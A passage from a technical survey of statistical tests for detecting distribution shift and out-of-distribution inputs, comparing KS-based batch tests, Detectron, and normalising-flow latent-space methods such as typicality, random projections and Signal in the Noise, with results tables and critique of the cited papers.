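Averaged over several image datasets and kinds of shift, this raised the power from 25 to 41 per cent with batches of 100, and from 59 to 80 per cent with batches of 1,000. The gain was largest for weak shifts. With moderately strong noise on half of the MNIST images and batches of 100, the power was 93 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for softmax outputs. With the strongest blur, the power was 92 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for softmax outputs. Arnal and colleagues drew reference samples no larger than the batch, which raises the corrected threshold for 100 images to 0.245. With 10,000 stored values the threshold would be 0.174, so both methods would do better in practice.

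The new numbers did not improve results for label shift. Arnal and colleagues had expected this, since the softmax outputs already summarise the network's information about the class. On clothing images, the last layer gave slightly lower average power than the softmax outputs (44.9 against 46.2 per cent), while a layer two steps earlier gave 53.7 per cent. Testing both sets of numbers together did not help much either, which they attributed to the stricter correction for the larger number of tests.

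Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, reduced each image to the classifier's confidence, measured by entropy, which is zero when the classifier puts all its probability on one class and largest when it spreads the probability evenly. They used 49,000 ImageNet images to compute confidence thresholds that known shares of in-distribution images should exceed, with a small statistical margin. The detector adds up the shortfalls in a new window of images and applies a t-test to the result.

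This method is close to a goodness-of-fit test. The share of images with confidence above a threshold is one minus the empirical distribution function at that threshold, so the method compares two distribution functions at about ten points. Unlike the KS test, it counts only falls in confidence, so it would miss a shift that made the classifier more confident.

With a ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the method's average AUROC over various shifts was 0.78 for windows of 10 images and 0.95 for windows of 50. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test on softmax outputs reached 0.61 and 0.87, and both methods reached 1.00 with 1,000 images. KS on the features of the last hidden layer did better than KS on softmax outputs with 10 images (0.72) but worse with 1,000 (0.86). On ImageNet-O, which contains photographs of objects outside the training classes, KS on features did much better, reaching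 0.97 with 20 images compared with 0.70 for KS on softmax outputs. Each setting had only 15 random splits, so small differences mean little.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues also stress speed. With a simulated reference set of a million images, their detector took less than a millisecond and KS on softmax outputs took 95 seconds. Much of that difference is avoidable, because their estimate of the computation KS needs includes sorting the whole reference set for every window. A monitor could sort it once and then look up only the values in each new window.

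### Learning to disagree

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) presents Detectron, a method that trains new classifiers for every batch. Each one is trained to agree with the original classifier on the training data but disagree with it as much as possible on the new batch. Disagreement is easy to learn on an unfamiliar batch, because what the new classifier learns from the training data doesn't determine its answers there, but difficult on an in-distribution batch, where it does.

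The training objective prioritizes agreement, and training stops early if accuracy on held-out data falls too far. Later classifiers concentrate on the inputs where the earlier ones still agreed. Ginsberg and colleagues ran the procedure on 100 in-distribution batches of the same size and took the 95th percentile of the disagreement rate as the threshold. A second version averages the predictions of all the classifiers, computes the entropy for each input, and uses a KS test to compare these entropies with those of in-distribution batches.

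The experiments used three naturally occurring shifts that reduced performance. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer set of photographs collected to resemble CIFAR-10, and the classifier's accuracy on it fell from 87 to 77 per cent. Camelyon17 consists of tissue images for detecting cancer, and accuracy fell from 93 to 81 per cent at a hospital outside the training data. In the third shift, a heart-disease model trained on patients from Cleveland and Hungary did much worse on patients from Switzerland and Long Beach.

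Three of the baselines were KS tests on softmax outputs, the entropy of an ensemble (several copies of the network trained separately), and relative Mahalanobis scores. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features lie from the centre of a fitted Gaussian, allowing for the Gaussian's spread in each direction. The relative version subtracts the distance to a Gaussian fitted to all classes together, which removes variation unrelated to class. The table shows the power in per cent at a false positive rate of 5 per cent, for batches of 10 and 50.

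| Method | CIFAR-10.1, 10 | 50 | Camelyon17, 10 | 50 | Heart disease, 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS on softmax outputs | 7 | 12 | 16 | 87 | 13 | 46 |
| KS on relative Mahalanobis scores | 5 | 4 | 16 | 89 | 11 | 66 |
| KS on ensemble entropy | 33 | 68 | 14 | 82 | 13 | 64 |
| Detectron with entropy | 35 | 92 | 97 | 100 | 45 | 100 |

The first and third rows both use the KS test, yet their power differs by 56 percentage points on 50 images from CIFAR-10.1. Much of the standard procedure's weakness on this dataset therefore comes from using the softmax outputs of a single network, rather than from the KS test. Detectron leads by a large margin on tissue images with batches of only ten. The heart-disease comparison is less fair, because Detectron used decision trees while the three KS baselines used a small neural network. Detectron also has to train up to five classifiers for each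 batch, whereas the KS test on softmax outputs needs only the outputs the classifier has already produced.

### Changes in correlation

All these versions of KS test one number at a time. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, measured how often this misses a change. They simulated in-distribution data with 100 independent standard normal coordinates, then changed the mean, the variance or the correlations of all the coordinates in the new data. Every method had the same computing budget. KS needs less computation per vector, so it could use 87,900 new vectors, while the most successful rival used 10,000. That rival estimates the KL divergence between batches of whole vectors and checks whether new data are further from the training data than reference data are. A second experiment gave KS only 5,000 vectors. The table shows the percentage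 of 100 runs in which each method missed the change.

| Change | KS, 87,900 vectors | KS, 5,000 | KL, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0.01 | 0 | 91 | 94 |
| Mean 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 91 |
| Variance 1.01 | 95 | 98 | 16 |
| Variance 1.05 | 0 | 88 | 0 |
| All correlations 0.05 | 91 | 95 | 5 |
| All correlations 0.08 | 99 | 95 | 0 |

(The paper gives the new data a mean of 1 in the last four rows, but KS would have detected a shift that large, so the mean must have been 0.) With no change, KS raised a false alarm in 5 of 100 runs with the larger sample and 6 of 100 with the smaller.

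The KS test detected small shifts of the mean partly because they affected every coordinate. A mean of 0.04 produces a gap of only 0.016 in each coordinate, less than half the corrected threshold of about 0.035 for 5,000 vectors. But there were 100 coordinates, and in every run sampling noise pushed the gap over the threshold in at least one of them.

More data did not help the tests detect correlations between coordinates, because the distribution of each coordinate was unchanged. Running 100 tests at once did not help either, because the Bonferroni correction keeps the probability of any rejection at or below 5 per cent however the coordinates depend on one another.

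Running a separate KS test on each softmax output can also miss a shift. Suppose a classifier with four classes assigns probability 0.5 each to cat and dog on half of the reference images, and 0.5 each to car and truck on the other half. On a new batch, it assigns 0.5 each to cat and car on half of the images, and 0.5 each to dog and truck on the other half. The new images are much stranger, but each class's output still equals 0.5 on half of the images and 0 on the rest, so all four KS tests find no difference.

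A KS test on a suitable combination of coordinates avoids the problem. When all correlations in the simulation rise to 0.05, the standard deviation of the sum of the 100 coordinates grows to 2.4 times its old value. This produces a gap of about 0.20, which reaches the 5 per cent threshold with about 45 vectors if the reference set is large. But the test has to use the right combination, because the variance along a random direction would typically change by only a few per cent. MMD and the KL method compare whole vectors, so they don't require choosing a combination, though the KL method was almost useless for detecting the small shifts of the mean.

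### Shifted batches and falling accuracy

Unless it is a chance false alarm, a rejection means that the population of inputs has changed, but it does not show which inputs are unusual. Rabanser and colleagues tried to find them by looking for images whose removal would sharply raise the p-value, but the results were unremarkable. The domain classifier was more useful because it scores each image by how confidently it assigns that image to the new data. The highest-scoring images are typical examples of the change rather than a list of OOD inputs. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a detector for individual inputs may suit the problem better when only 10 per cent of a batch is unusual.

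The test can reject a batch even when the classifier is no less accurate on it. In one experiment, the reference images showed objects photographed from one half of a full turn, and the new images showed the same objects from the other half. The test rejected, but accuracy did not fall. The test also found a difference between MNIST's training and test images, a split that researchers usually treat as random. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open and centred. A KS test on their pixels gave a p-value of $2.7 \times 10^{-10}$, below the corrected threshold of $6.3 \times 10^{-5}$, but the difference did not harm the classifier.

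Batch size can affect detection more than the size of the accuracy loss does. Shrinking ImageNet photographs to 90 per cent of their size reduced the accuracy of Bar-Shalom and colleagues' ResNet-50 by less than 2 percentage points, but a KS test on softmax outputs perfectly separated windows of 1,000 such images from ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10.1, where accuracy fell by 10 points, the same kind of test detected only 12 per cent of batches of 50.

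Rabanser and colleagues therefore suggest having people label the images that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to the new data, then checking the original classifier's accuracy on them. This required labels for between 0.1% and 1% of the images. The method worked in their experiments, but it requires someone who can label the images correctly.

Recent systems still use the basic design. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes a monitor that uses a KS test to compare a safety classifier's latest scores with a fixed reference set, and an MMD test on the classifier's embeddings. Such a monitor repeats its test for months, which adds further false alarms. In medicine, where correct diagnoses often arrive late or never, *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) reports that MMD on the predicted probabilities of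 14 diseases detected changes that COVID-19 caused in chest X-rays. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) uses KS tests on entropy and on relative Mahalanobis scores as baselines for a newer detector.

None of these tests can detect a change in the correct answers when the inputs stay the same. If a bank's customers look the same as they did last year but more of them now default, a model that predicts defaults becomes less accurate, even though the distributions of its inputs and outputs haven't changed. Tan and colleagues call this real drift, and detecting it requires labels.

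## Experiments on groups of inputs in a flow's latent space

A flow gives each input in a batch a density and a latent vector, and a group test can use either. Densities are easy to test because each input contributes one number, but very different images can have similar densities. A latent vector keeps all the information in the image, but it has thousands of coordinates, and the KS test compares lists of single numbers. Most experiments with group tests date from 2019 to 2022 and used images of 32 by 32 pixels or smaller. Newer flow-based detectors, such as that of Bomatter and colleagues, test single inputs.

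### Tests on likelihoods

Nalisnick and colleagues used a two-sample KS test on log densities as a baseline for their typicality test, which uses only a batch's average log density. They held out 5,000 images to set the typicality threshold and divided another 5,000 into batches of 2, 10 and 25. They ran every test at the 1 per cent significance level on ten random splits of the images. Besides Glow, they trained two generative models that are not flows. PixelCNN predicts each pixel from the ones before it, and a variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses each image into a short latent vector and reconstructs the image from it. The table shows the percentage of batches flagged, first for batches of 10 and then for batches of 25. NotMNIST is a set of letters in many typefaces.

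| Model and training data | Tested on | Typicality | KS on log densities | Latent length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, clothing | MNIST | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 0, 0 |
| Glow, clothing | NotMNIST | 69, 100 | 61, 98 | 100, 100 |
| PixelCNN, clothing | NotMNIST | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | – |
| VAE, clothing | MNIST | 94, 96 | 100, 100 | – |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 19, 35 |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 20, 74 | 29, 89 | 15, 57 |

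KS did best on the hardest pair of photograph collections, in the last row. Nalisnick and colleagues point out that KS responds to any difference between two distributions of log densities, while the typicality test responds only to a difference in their means. That would explain the result if the log densities of the two collections also differ in spread or shape, but the researchers did not check whether they do.

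With batches of two, the KS test flagged nothing. The typicality test flagged 98 per cent of pairs when a Glow trained on house numbers received CIFAR-10 images, so pairs contained enough information to detect the shift. The KS test's p-value formula probably explains its failure. For large samples the p-value is approximately $2e^{-2nD^2}$, where $n$ is the sample size and $D$ is the largest gap between the sample and reference cumulative distributions. Since $D$ is at most 1, this approximation cannot give a p-value below 0.037 for two values, and a test that uses it can never reject at the 1 per cent level. An exact calculation would reject whenever both values fell in the lowest 7 per cent of the reference distribution or both fell in the highest 7 per cent.

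PixelCNN gave images of letters almost the same densities as images of clothing, so no test on densities could distinguish the two. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test flagged every batch of 10 letter images because Nalisnick and colleagues applied it to the gradient of the log density with respect to each pixel, which keeps far more information about the image than the density alone.

The test of latent length missed every batch of handwritten digits. Nalisnick and colleagues suggest that the typicality test does better here because the density also reflects how much the flow stretches space, but they did not test this explanation either.

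### Fitting a Gaussian to the latent vectors

Zhang, Liu and colleagues worked with the latent vectors themselves. Their method computes the mean $\hat\mu$ and covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$ of the latent vectors in a batch, and scores the batch by the KL divergence between the Gaussian with that mean and covariance and the standard normal:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left\{ -\log\lvert\hat\Sigma\rvert + \operatorname{tr}\hat\Sigma + \hat\mu^\top\hat\mu - D \right\}.$$

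A coordinate with variance $s$ and no correlation with the others contributes $\tfrac{1}{2}(s - 1 - \ln s)$, which is zero at $s=1$ and positive on either side. The score therefore rises when latent vectors are either too spread out or too concentrated. It also rises when coordinates are correlated or the mean is shifted.

The score does not require the latent vectors to be Gaussian. Among all distributions with a given mean and covariance, the Gaussian has the smallest KL divergence from the standard normal, so the score is a lower bound on the true divergence if the mean and covariance are estimated accurately. In many cases the latent vectors were roughly Gaussian anyway. Zhang, Liu and colleagues applied a multivariate Shapiro-Wilk test to the latent vectors of 2,000 images at a time. Under a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the latent vectors of house numbers passed with a p-value of 0.25.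 The test ignores the mean and covariance, so this does not mean that the vectors followed $N(0,I)$. Under a Glow trained on house numbers, the latent vectors of CIFAR-10 images failed with a p-value below $10^{-6}$.

The score fails on small batches because the covariance matrix of $m$ vectors is singular unless $m$ exceeds the number of coordinates. A singular matrix has determinant zero, which makes the score infinite for every batch, in-distribution or not. Zhang, Liu and colleagues avoided this by splitting the latent vectors. Their Glow model has 768 latent numbers, arranged in 48 channels of 4 by 4, and they treated each channel as a separate vector of length 16. Ten images then supply 480 short vectors, and the covariance matrix has only 136 distinct entries to estimate instead of 295,296. The test can still detect correlations between neighbouring positions, but not between channels.

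With this change, a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.976 for batches of 5 and 0.998 for batches of 10. The typicality test did equally well on this pair, but when the researchers doubled the contrast of the house numbers, its AUROC for batches of 10 fell to 0.27, while the KL method's rose to 1.00. The KL method also reached 1.00 on CIFAR-10 images under a flow trained on celebrity faces, where typicality scored 0.02. Zhang, Liu and colleagues concede that the comparison on faces may be unfair, because their flow gave training faces different densities from new faces. On a shrunken version of ImageNet, the KL method scored 0.95 and typicality scored 1.00.

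Abolfazli, Zaeri Amirani and colleagues (2024) generalise the problem with large covariance matrices in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Maximum Entropy Coding*. The more quantities a test estimates from the batch, the further the data must depart from the reference before the test detects the difference. Their method combines simple statistics, such as latent length, with covariance matrices of varying complexity, and penalises the complex ones. It had a higher AUROC than a multidimensional KS test in each of six simulations with Gaussian or nearly Gaussian data. However, these simulations suit the method because it is built around Gaussian alternatives.

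### Random projections

A multidimensional KS test is awkward to define. To define the empirical distribution function in several dimensions, someone has to choose a direction for "below" on every axis, and the answer depends on the choice. Jiang, Sun and Yu (2022), in *Revisiting Flow Generative Models for Group-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*, avoided the problem by projecting latent vectors onto random lines. Their one-sample test has five steps:

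1. Run the flow backwards on a batch of $b$ inputs to get $b$ latent vectors.
2. Draw 50 random directions, each a vector $w$ of length 1, and use the same ones for every batch.
3. Project every latent vector onto every direction, which gives 50 lists of $b$ numbers $w^\top z$.
4. Compute the KS statistic of each list against $N(0,1)$.
5. Average the 50 statistics. A high average suggests an out-of-distribution batch.

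The Cramér-Wold theorem, which also underlies SIGReg, guarantees only that two different distributions differ along some direction. A sharper 2007 version by Cuesta-Albertos, Fraiman and Ransford justifies choosing directions at random. Suppose two distributions differ and their moments do not grow too fast, a condition that Gaussians satisfy. Then their projections have the same distribution only along a set of directions of measure zero, so their projections onto a random direction will almost surely differ.

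Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with two standard normal coordinates that have a correlation of 0.8. A KS test on either coordinate detects no deviation from the standard normal. But the projection onto a direction at angle $\theta$ to the first axis has variance $1 + 0.8\sin 2\theta$, which equals 1 only on the axes and is 0.2 at $\theta = 135^\circ$.

The theorem is about whole distributions, but the number of inputs a test needs depends heavily on the direction. On the falling diagonal, the gap between the distribution functions is 0.185, which reaches the 5 per cent KS threshold with about 54 inputs. The test needs about 370 inputs on the rising diagonal, where the variance is 1.8, and about 7,500 in a direction five degrees from an axis. If the same two correlated coordinates were part of a vector of 3,072 coordinates, their correlation would typically change the variance along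 a random direction by less than one part in a thousand. Projected tests showed the same weakness against covariance errors with LeJEPA's features.

The method works with batches of 5 or 10 because it averages the KS statistic over many random directions. Under the null hypothesis, projections onto perpendicular directions are independent, and 50 random directions in a 3,072-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. The KS statistic of ten standard normal numbers has a mean of about 0.26 and a standard deviation of 0.08. Averaging 50 nearly independent values reduces that standard deviation to about 0.011, so even a small systematic increase is detectable. With real images the projections are less independent, and Jiang and colleagues found little benefit from more than about 50 directions.

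Averaging also limits what the test can detect. Rotating the whole batch of latent vectors has the same effect as choosing different random directions, so the average over many directions depends almost entirely on the vectors' lengths and the angles between them. The one-sample test can detect vectors that are too long or too short, or that point in similar directions. It would miss a batch of vectors made of random +1s and −1s, whose lengths and angles are typical even though their histograms are far from a bell curve. Lengths and angles are still informative in practice. Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that the latent coordinates of out-of-distribution images were more strongly correlated than those of in-distribution images in all their experiments.

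### Results with RealNVP

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on RealNVP, a flow built from coupling layers, and on Glow. The table gives RealNVP's AUROCs for batches of 5 and then 10. LSUN contains images of scenes such as bedrooms and kitchens.

| Trained on | Tested on | Typicality | KL method, mean only | KS, one-sample | KS, two-sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | MNIST | 0.77, 0.82 | 0.95, 0.96 | 0.99, 1.00 | 0.99, 1.00 |
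| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.89, 0.95 | 0.29, 0.35 | 0.88, 0.99 | 0.83, 0.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 0.67, 0.81 | 0.90, 0.99 | 0.76, 0.89 | 0.77, 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.60, 0.70 | 0.72, 0.81 | 0.61, 0.66 | 0.62, 0.70 |
| CIFAR-100 | Faces | 0.42, 0.46 | 0.83, 0.97 | 0.74, 0.88 | 0.74, 0.88 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.89, 0.95 | 0.93, 0.98 |
| Faces | House numbers | 0.78, 0.81 | 0.80, 0.99 | 0.97, 1.00 | 0.96, 1.00 |

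Other methods often do better than the KS tests, but with this flow the KS tests never fall below chance, whereas typicality and the KL method both sometimes do. With batches of 20, the KS tests score 0.98 or more on every pair shown except LSUN.

The KL method's scores of 0.29 and 0.35 against house numbers need a caveat. Jiang and colleagues ran into the singular covariance matrices and kept only the term $\hat\mu^\top\hat\mu$, the squared length of the batch's mean latent vector. They did not split the latent vectors into channels. The shortened score has a bias that probably explains the failure. For $m$ independent latent vectors with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, its average is

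$$\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + \frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}{m}.$$

With 3,072 standard normal coordinates and a batch of 5, the second part is 614. If house numbers have a latent variance of 0.5, it is only 307, and their mean must be far from zero to make up the difference. Otherwise, the score ranks house numbers as more normal than photographs. The second part shrinks as the batch grows, and the AUROC rose slightly, to 0.46, with batches of 20. The full KL score avoids this problem because its covariance terms penalise vectors that are too concentrated. The result also depends on the flow, since the shortened score reached AUROCs of 0.96 and 1.00 on Glow for the same pair.

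Jiang and colleagues also tried other measures in place of KS. One was the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence, which did worse than both KS and Cramér-von Mises in a test of CIFAR-10 against house numbers with ten directions and batches of 10 and 20. This divergence requires a density estimate, which they made by sorting the projected values into 20 bins. A batch of 10 leaves at least half the bins empty, which may explain the worse result, though they did not vary the number of bins.

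Neither KS nor Cramér-von Mises was consistently better. For batches of 5, the one-sample KS test scored 0.86 against house numbers and Cramér-von Mises scored 0.77, but Cramér-von Mises scored about 0.02 higher against faces and LSUN. Jiang and colleagues prefer KS overall, but its advantage comes from the pairs that include house numbers. They did not try AD, which should do better than KS when the out-of-distribution latent vectors are too spread out.

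### When the flow fits badly

The one-sample test assumes that in-distribution latent vectors follow $N(0,I)$. Jiang and colleagues' second version replaces $N(0,1)$ in the fourth step with the projections of the training images onto the same direction, and runs a two-sample KS test.

Switching from the one-sample to the two-sample test made little difference on RealNVP but was essential on Glow. With a Glow trained on clothing and batches of 10, the one-sample test had an AUROC of 0.11 against handwritten digits and 0.00 against Japanese characters. With a Glow trained on house numbers, it scored 0.01 against CIFAR-10. The two-sample test scored 1.00, 1.00 and 0.99 on the same comparisons. An AUROC of zero means that every out-of-distribution batch fitted the standard normal better than every in-distribution batch. The one-sample statistic then separated the two populations perfectly but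 in the wrong direction, so setting thresholds on both of its tails from in-distribution batches would also have worked.

The same thing happened outside image recognition. Jiang and colleagues trained a RealNVP on ten-second strips of brain signals (EEG) and tested it on heart signals (ECG) in batches of 10. The one-sample test scored 0.50, which is chance level, the two-sample test 0.92, and the typicality test 0.15. When they trained on ECG and tested on EEG, every method scored at least 0.90.

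Some of the two-sample test's advantage comes from the experimental design. Jiang and colleagues used the test's results on validation data to choose how long to train each flow, and they report that the other methods are more sensitive to training time. For the Glow trained on CIFAR-10, they chose only two passes through the data.

### Similar datasets

LSUN was the hardest dataset in the RealNVP table. Jiang and colleagues compared the mean and variance of each pixel and found that CIFAR-10 and LSUN were close on both, while house numbers had clearly different variances. They conclude that LSUN is harder to detect because it is more like CIFAR-10. On RealNVP, increasing the batch size to 100 images raised the one-sample and two-sample tests to 0.97 and 1.00. On Glow, the two-sample test fell from 0.60 to 0.55 as the batch grew from 5 to 20 images, while the typicality test rose from 0.86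 to 0.99. The flow's latent space or density therefore contained a difference that the two-sample test missed, so the similarity of the images cannot be the whole explanation.

CIFAR-100 has the same kind of small photographs as CIFAR-10, but in 100 other classes. Nearly all the tests detected it poorly when the flow was trained on CIFAR-10. Jiang and colleagues report results near chance for their own tests and the two rival methods. Nalisnick and colleagues' test flagged only about 20 per cent of batches, even with 150 images per batch, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues reached an AUROC of about 0.70 with batches of 200.

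Papers give three explanations for why CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are hard to tell apart. Nalisnick and colleagues say, incorrectly, that CIFAR-10 is a subset of CIFAR-100; the two have different classes. Jiang and colleagues say that the datasets are similar. Zhang, Liu and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the flow, which did not generate recognisable CIFAR-10 images, but they did not try a better one. Two of their other results suggest that neither similarity nor the flow is a complete explanation. With the same kind of flow and batches of 250 images, they scored each batch only by how widely the correlations between latent coordinates varied, and got an AUROC above 0.90. With a VAE that had only 32 latent coordinates, the KL method reached an AUROC above 0.98 on batches of 150. So the datasets can be told apart with a statistic that measures dependence between coordinates and enough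 images to estimate it.

### Generation quality and detection

Jiang and colleagues found several cases where modeling the training data better did not make a flow better at detecting other data. They trained a small Glow and a larger one on CIFAR-10 and tested both on house numbers in batches of 10. The larger one generated noticeably better images, but its AUROCs were 0.96 on the one-sample test and 0.95 on the two-sample test, compared with 0.99 on both tests for the small one. The difference was larger for RealNVP trained on faces and tested on CIFAR-10. A flow with a single block, which produced blurrier faces, had AUROCs of 0.98 and 0.99, while one with 16 blocks had 0.88 on both tests.

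Longer training usually helped. The 16-block RealNVP improved from 0.78 after 10 passes through the data to 0.88 after 200. But with the larger Glow, the two-sample test's score on house numbers fell from 0.96 after 5 passes to 0.84 after 200.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that a worse flow sends both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images further from the standard normal, and sometimes further from each other. This is possible, but they did not measure those distances. Kirichenko and colleagues had found that narrower networks inside the coupling layers improved detection by density, which fits the result for Glow but not the one for RealNVP, where the better detector had wider networks and fewer blocks. Jiang and colleagues also report only one trained flow for each setting, so a difference as small as 0.03 could be due to random variation in training.

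Testing in the latent space of a poor flow can still work better than testing on pixels. Jiang and colleagues ran the two-sample test with random projections directly on pixels, again with batches of 10. With house numbers as the training data and CIFAR-10 as the test data, the AUROC was 0.62 on pixels, 0.98 in RealNVP's latent space and 0.99 in Glow's. For CIFAR-10 against faces, however, the AUROC on pixels was 0.96, between RealNVP's 0.93 and Glow's 0.99.

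## Experiments on single inputs in a flow's latent space

A deployed system often has to test each input as it arrives, using only the coordinates of that input's latent vector. KS and AD don't depend on the order of these coordinates, so a detector also needs a statistic that does. An early experiment, from 2020, used only an order-dependent statistic.

### A test for white noise

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, treated an image as a sequence of 3,072 numbers. Transforming such a sequence into fully independent numbers requires an almost perfect generative model, so they settled for white noise, in which the values have equal variance and are uncorrelated but may still depend on one another.

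The simplest version of the test needs no neural network. It predicts each value linearly from the values before it, subtracts the prediction and rescales the residual. On in-distribution images the residuals are uncorrelated by construction, if the training data give a good estimate of the covariances. A second version makes the predictions with PixelCNN++, a successor to PixelCNN. A third applies the linear method to the part of the image that a VAE fails to reconstruct.

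The Box-Pierce statistic then measures the correlation that remains:

$$Q = d \sum_{l} \hat\rho_l^2,$$

where $d$ is the length of the sequence and $\hat\rho_l$ is the estimated correlation between values $l$ places apart. With independent numbers, each term contributes about 1 on average. A true correlation of 0.1 at a single lag adds about 31 when $d = 3072$. Wang and colleagues used only lags that are multiples of 96, the number of values in one row of the image, so the test compares pixels directly above one another. In out-of-distribution images the leftover correlation was concentrated at these lags, and the other lags contributed mostly noise.

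This test can catch vectors that pass every test of length. For example, a vector that alternates between two numbers whose squares add up to 2 has a squared length of exactly $d$, which is as typical as possible, but its values two places apart are identical.

With PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.97 against celebrity faces and 0.83 against house numbers. The linear version scored 0.67 and 0.95, respectively. The density from the same linear model, which amounts to one multivariate Gaussian, had an AUROC of only 0.02 against house numbers. Likelihood can therefore rank out-of-distribution images above in-distribution ones even without a deep network.

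Wang and colleagues concluded from the linear test's success that the usual pairs of datasets differ in low-level properties such as texture, so a detector can separate them without recognising what the images show. For a harder comparison, they removed the vehicles and all animals except insects from CIFAR-100. The remaining classes were unlike those of CIFAR-10, but the photographs came from the same source. The linear test's score fell to 0.60 and the PixelCNN++ version's to 0.58, while the VAE version scored 0.84. On synthetic images whose content differed less, the white-noise test no longer did consistently better than plain likelihood.

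### Signal in the Noise

The method that Bomatter and colleagues published in May 2026, called Signal in the Noise, tests both the histogram and the order of the latent coordinates. It uses a continuous normalising flow, in which a neural network gives a velocity for every point and time, and following the velocities from time 0 to time 1 carries noise to an image. Flow matching is a simple way to train the network. Each training step mixes a noise vector $z$ with an image $x$,

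$$x_t = (1-t)z + tx,$$

and trains the network to predict $x - z$ from $x_t$ and $t$. To test an image, a numerical solver follows the velocities backwards from time 1 to time 0.

The first statistic is AD, computed on the 3,072 latent coordinates against the standard normal distribution. The second comes from the power spectrum, which splits the vector into waves of different frequencies and gives the strength of each. Independent noise has no preferred frequency, although chance makes some waves stronger than others. The coefficient of variation (CV) measures how uneven the spectrum is:

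$$S_{CV} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the power}}{\text{mean of the power}}.$$

For independent Gaussian numbers, the powers follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so the CV is close to 1. With 3,072 numbers, it varies by only about 0.026 from one noise vector to the next. Correlation between coordinates concentrates power in a few frequencies and raises the CV. Sorting a typical noise vector from smallest to largest raises its CV to nearly 20 without changing its AD statistic. AD can detect a doubling of every coordinate, which leaves the CV unchanged.

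Because the two statistics are on different scales, Bomatter and colleagues convert each one to a quantile, the share of in-distribution calibration images with an equal or lower value. They use the larger quantile as the score, so an extreme value on either statistic is enough to flag an image.

The earlier paper *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* instead used Fisher's method, which multiplies the p-values, to combine the typicality test with a test based on the gradient of the likelihood. If two independent tests both give a p-value of 0.05, the combined p-value is 0.017 with Fisher's method and 0.098 with the maximum rule. If one p-value is 0.001 and the other is 0.5, the maximum rule gives the smaller value, 0.002 compared with 0.004. The maximum rule therefore suits departures that only one of the tests can detect.

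### Results on other datasets

Bomatter and colleagues compared their method with density of states estimation (DoSE) as well as with likelihood and typicality. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Morningstar, Ham and colleagues, 2020) introduced DoSE, which computes several statistics for an input and estimates how common each value is among training images. For a flow, the statistics are the log density of the image, the log density of its latent vector and the log determinant. The first is the sum of the other two, so it can be ordinary even when both of the others are unusual. With a Glow trained on faces, DoSE had an AUROC of 0.86 against CIFAR-10, compared with 0.63 for the typicality test.

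The table gives the AUROCs that Bomatter and colleagues obtained with one flow per training set. The last column adds Wang and colleagues' linear white-noise test, which Bomatter and colleagues did not include among their baselines.

| Trained on | Tested on | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE | Signal in the Noise | Linear white noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.946 | 0.95 |
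| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.671 | 0.67 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.986 | – |
| House numbers | Faces | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.996 | – |
| Faces | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.910 | 0.90 |
| Faces | House numbers | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.986 | 0.99 |

Signal in the Noise is clearly the best of the four methods that share a flow, and it also beat two other baselines on every pair. The first, WAIC, trains five flows and penalises disagreement between them. It scored 0.332 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers. The second corrects the likelihood for the image's size as a compressed PNG. It scored 0.782 on that pair but 0.077 when the flow was trained on faces and tested on house numbers.

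The last column shows that, on all four shared pairs, a linear model from 2020 comes within about 0.01 of a flow that took 20 hours to train. The comparison is inexact because the two groups may have cropped the faces differently, but it suggests that results on these pairs do not show what the flow contributes. Bomatter and colleagues did not test CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the pair on which low-level differences help least.

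The lead over DoSE may also depend on the flow. Morningstar and colleagues reported that DoSE with Glow scored 0.973 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers and 0.976 against faces, both higher than the scores in Signal in the Noise. Plain likelihood also differed between the two studies, scoring 0.914 against faces with their Glow and 0.496 with the newer flow. Bomatter and colleagues give a confidence interval of 0.943 to 0.949 for their result on house numbers, but they computed it by resampling the test images, so it doesn't include variation from retraining the flow.

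Signal in the Noise has a practical advantage that AUROC does not measure. With a flow trained on CIFAR-10, the 150 images with the lowest likelihood were all CIFAR-10 photographs, as were most of DoSE's 150 highest-scoring images. The 150 images that Signal in the Noise scored highest were mostly house numbers, so someone with time to inspect only the most suspicious images would mostly see out-of-distribution ones.

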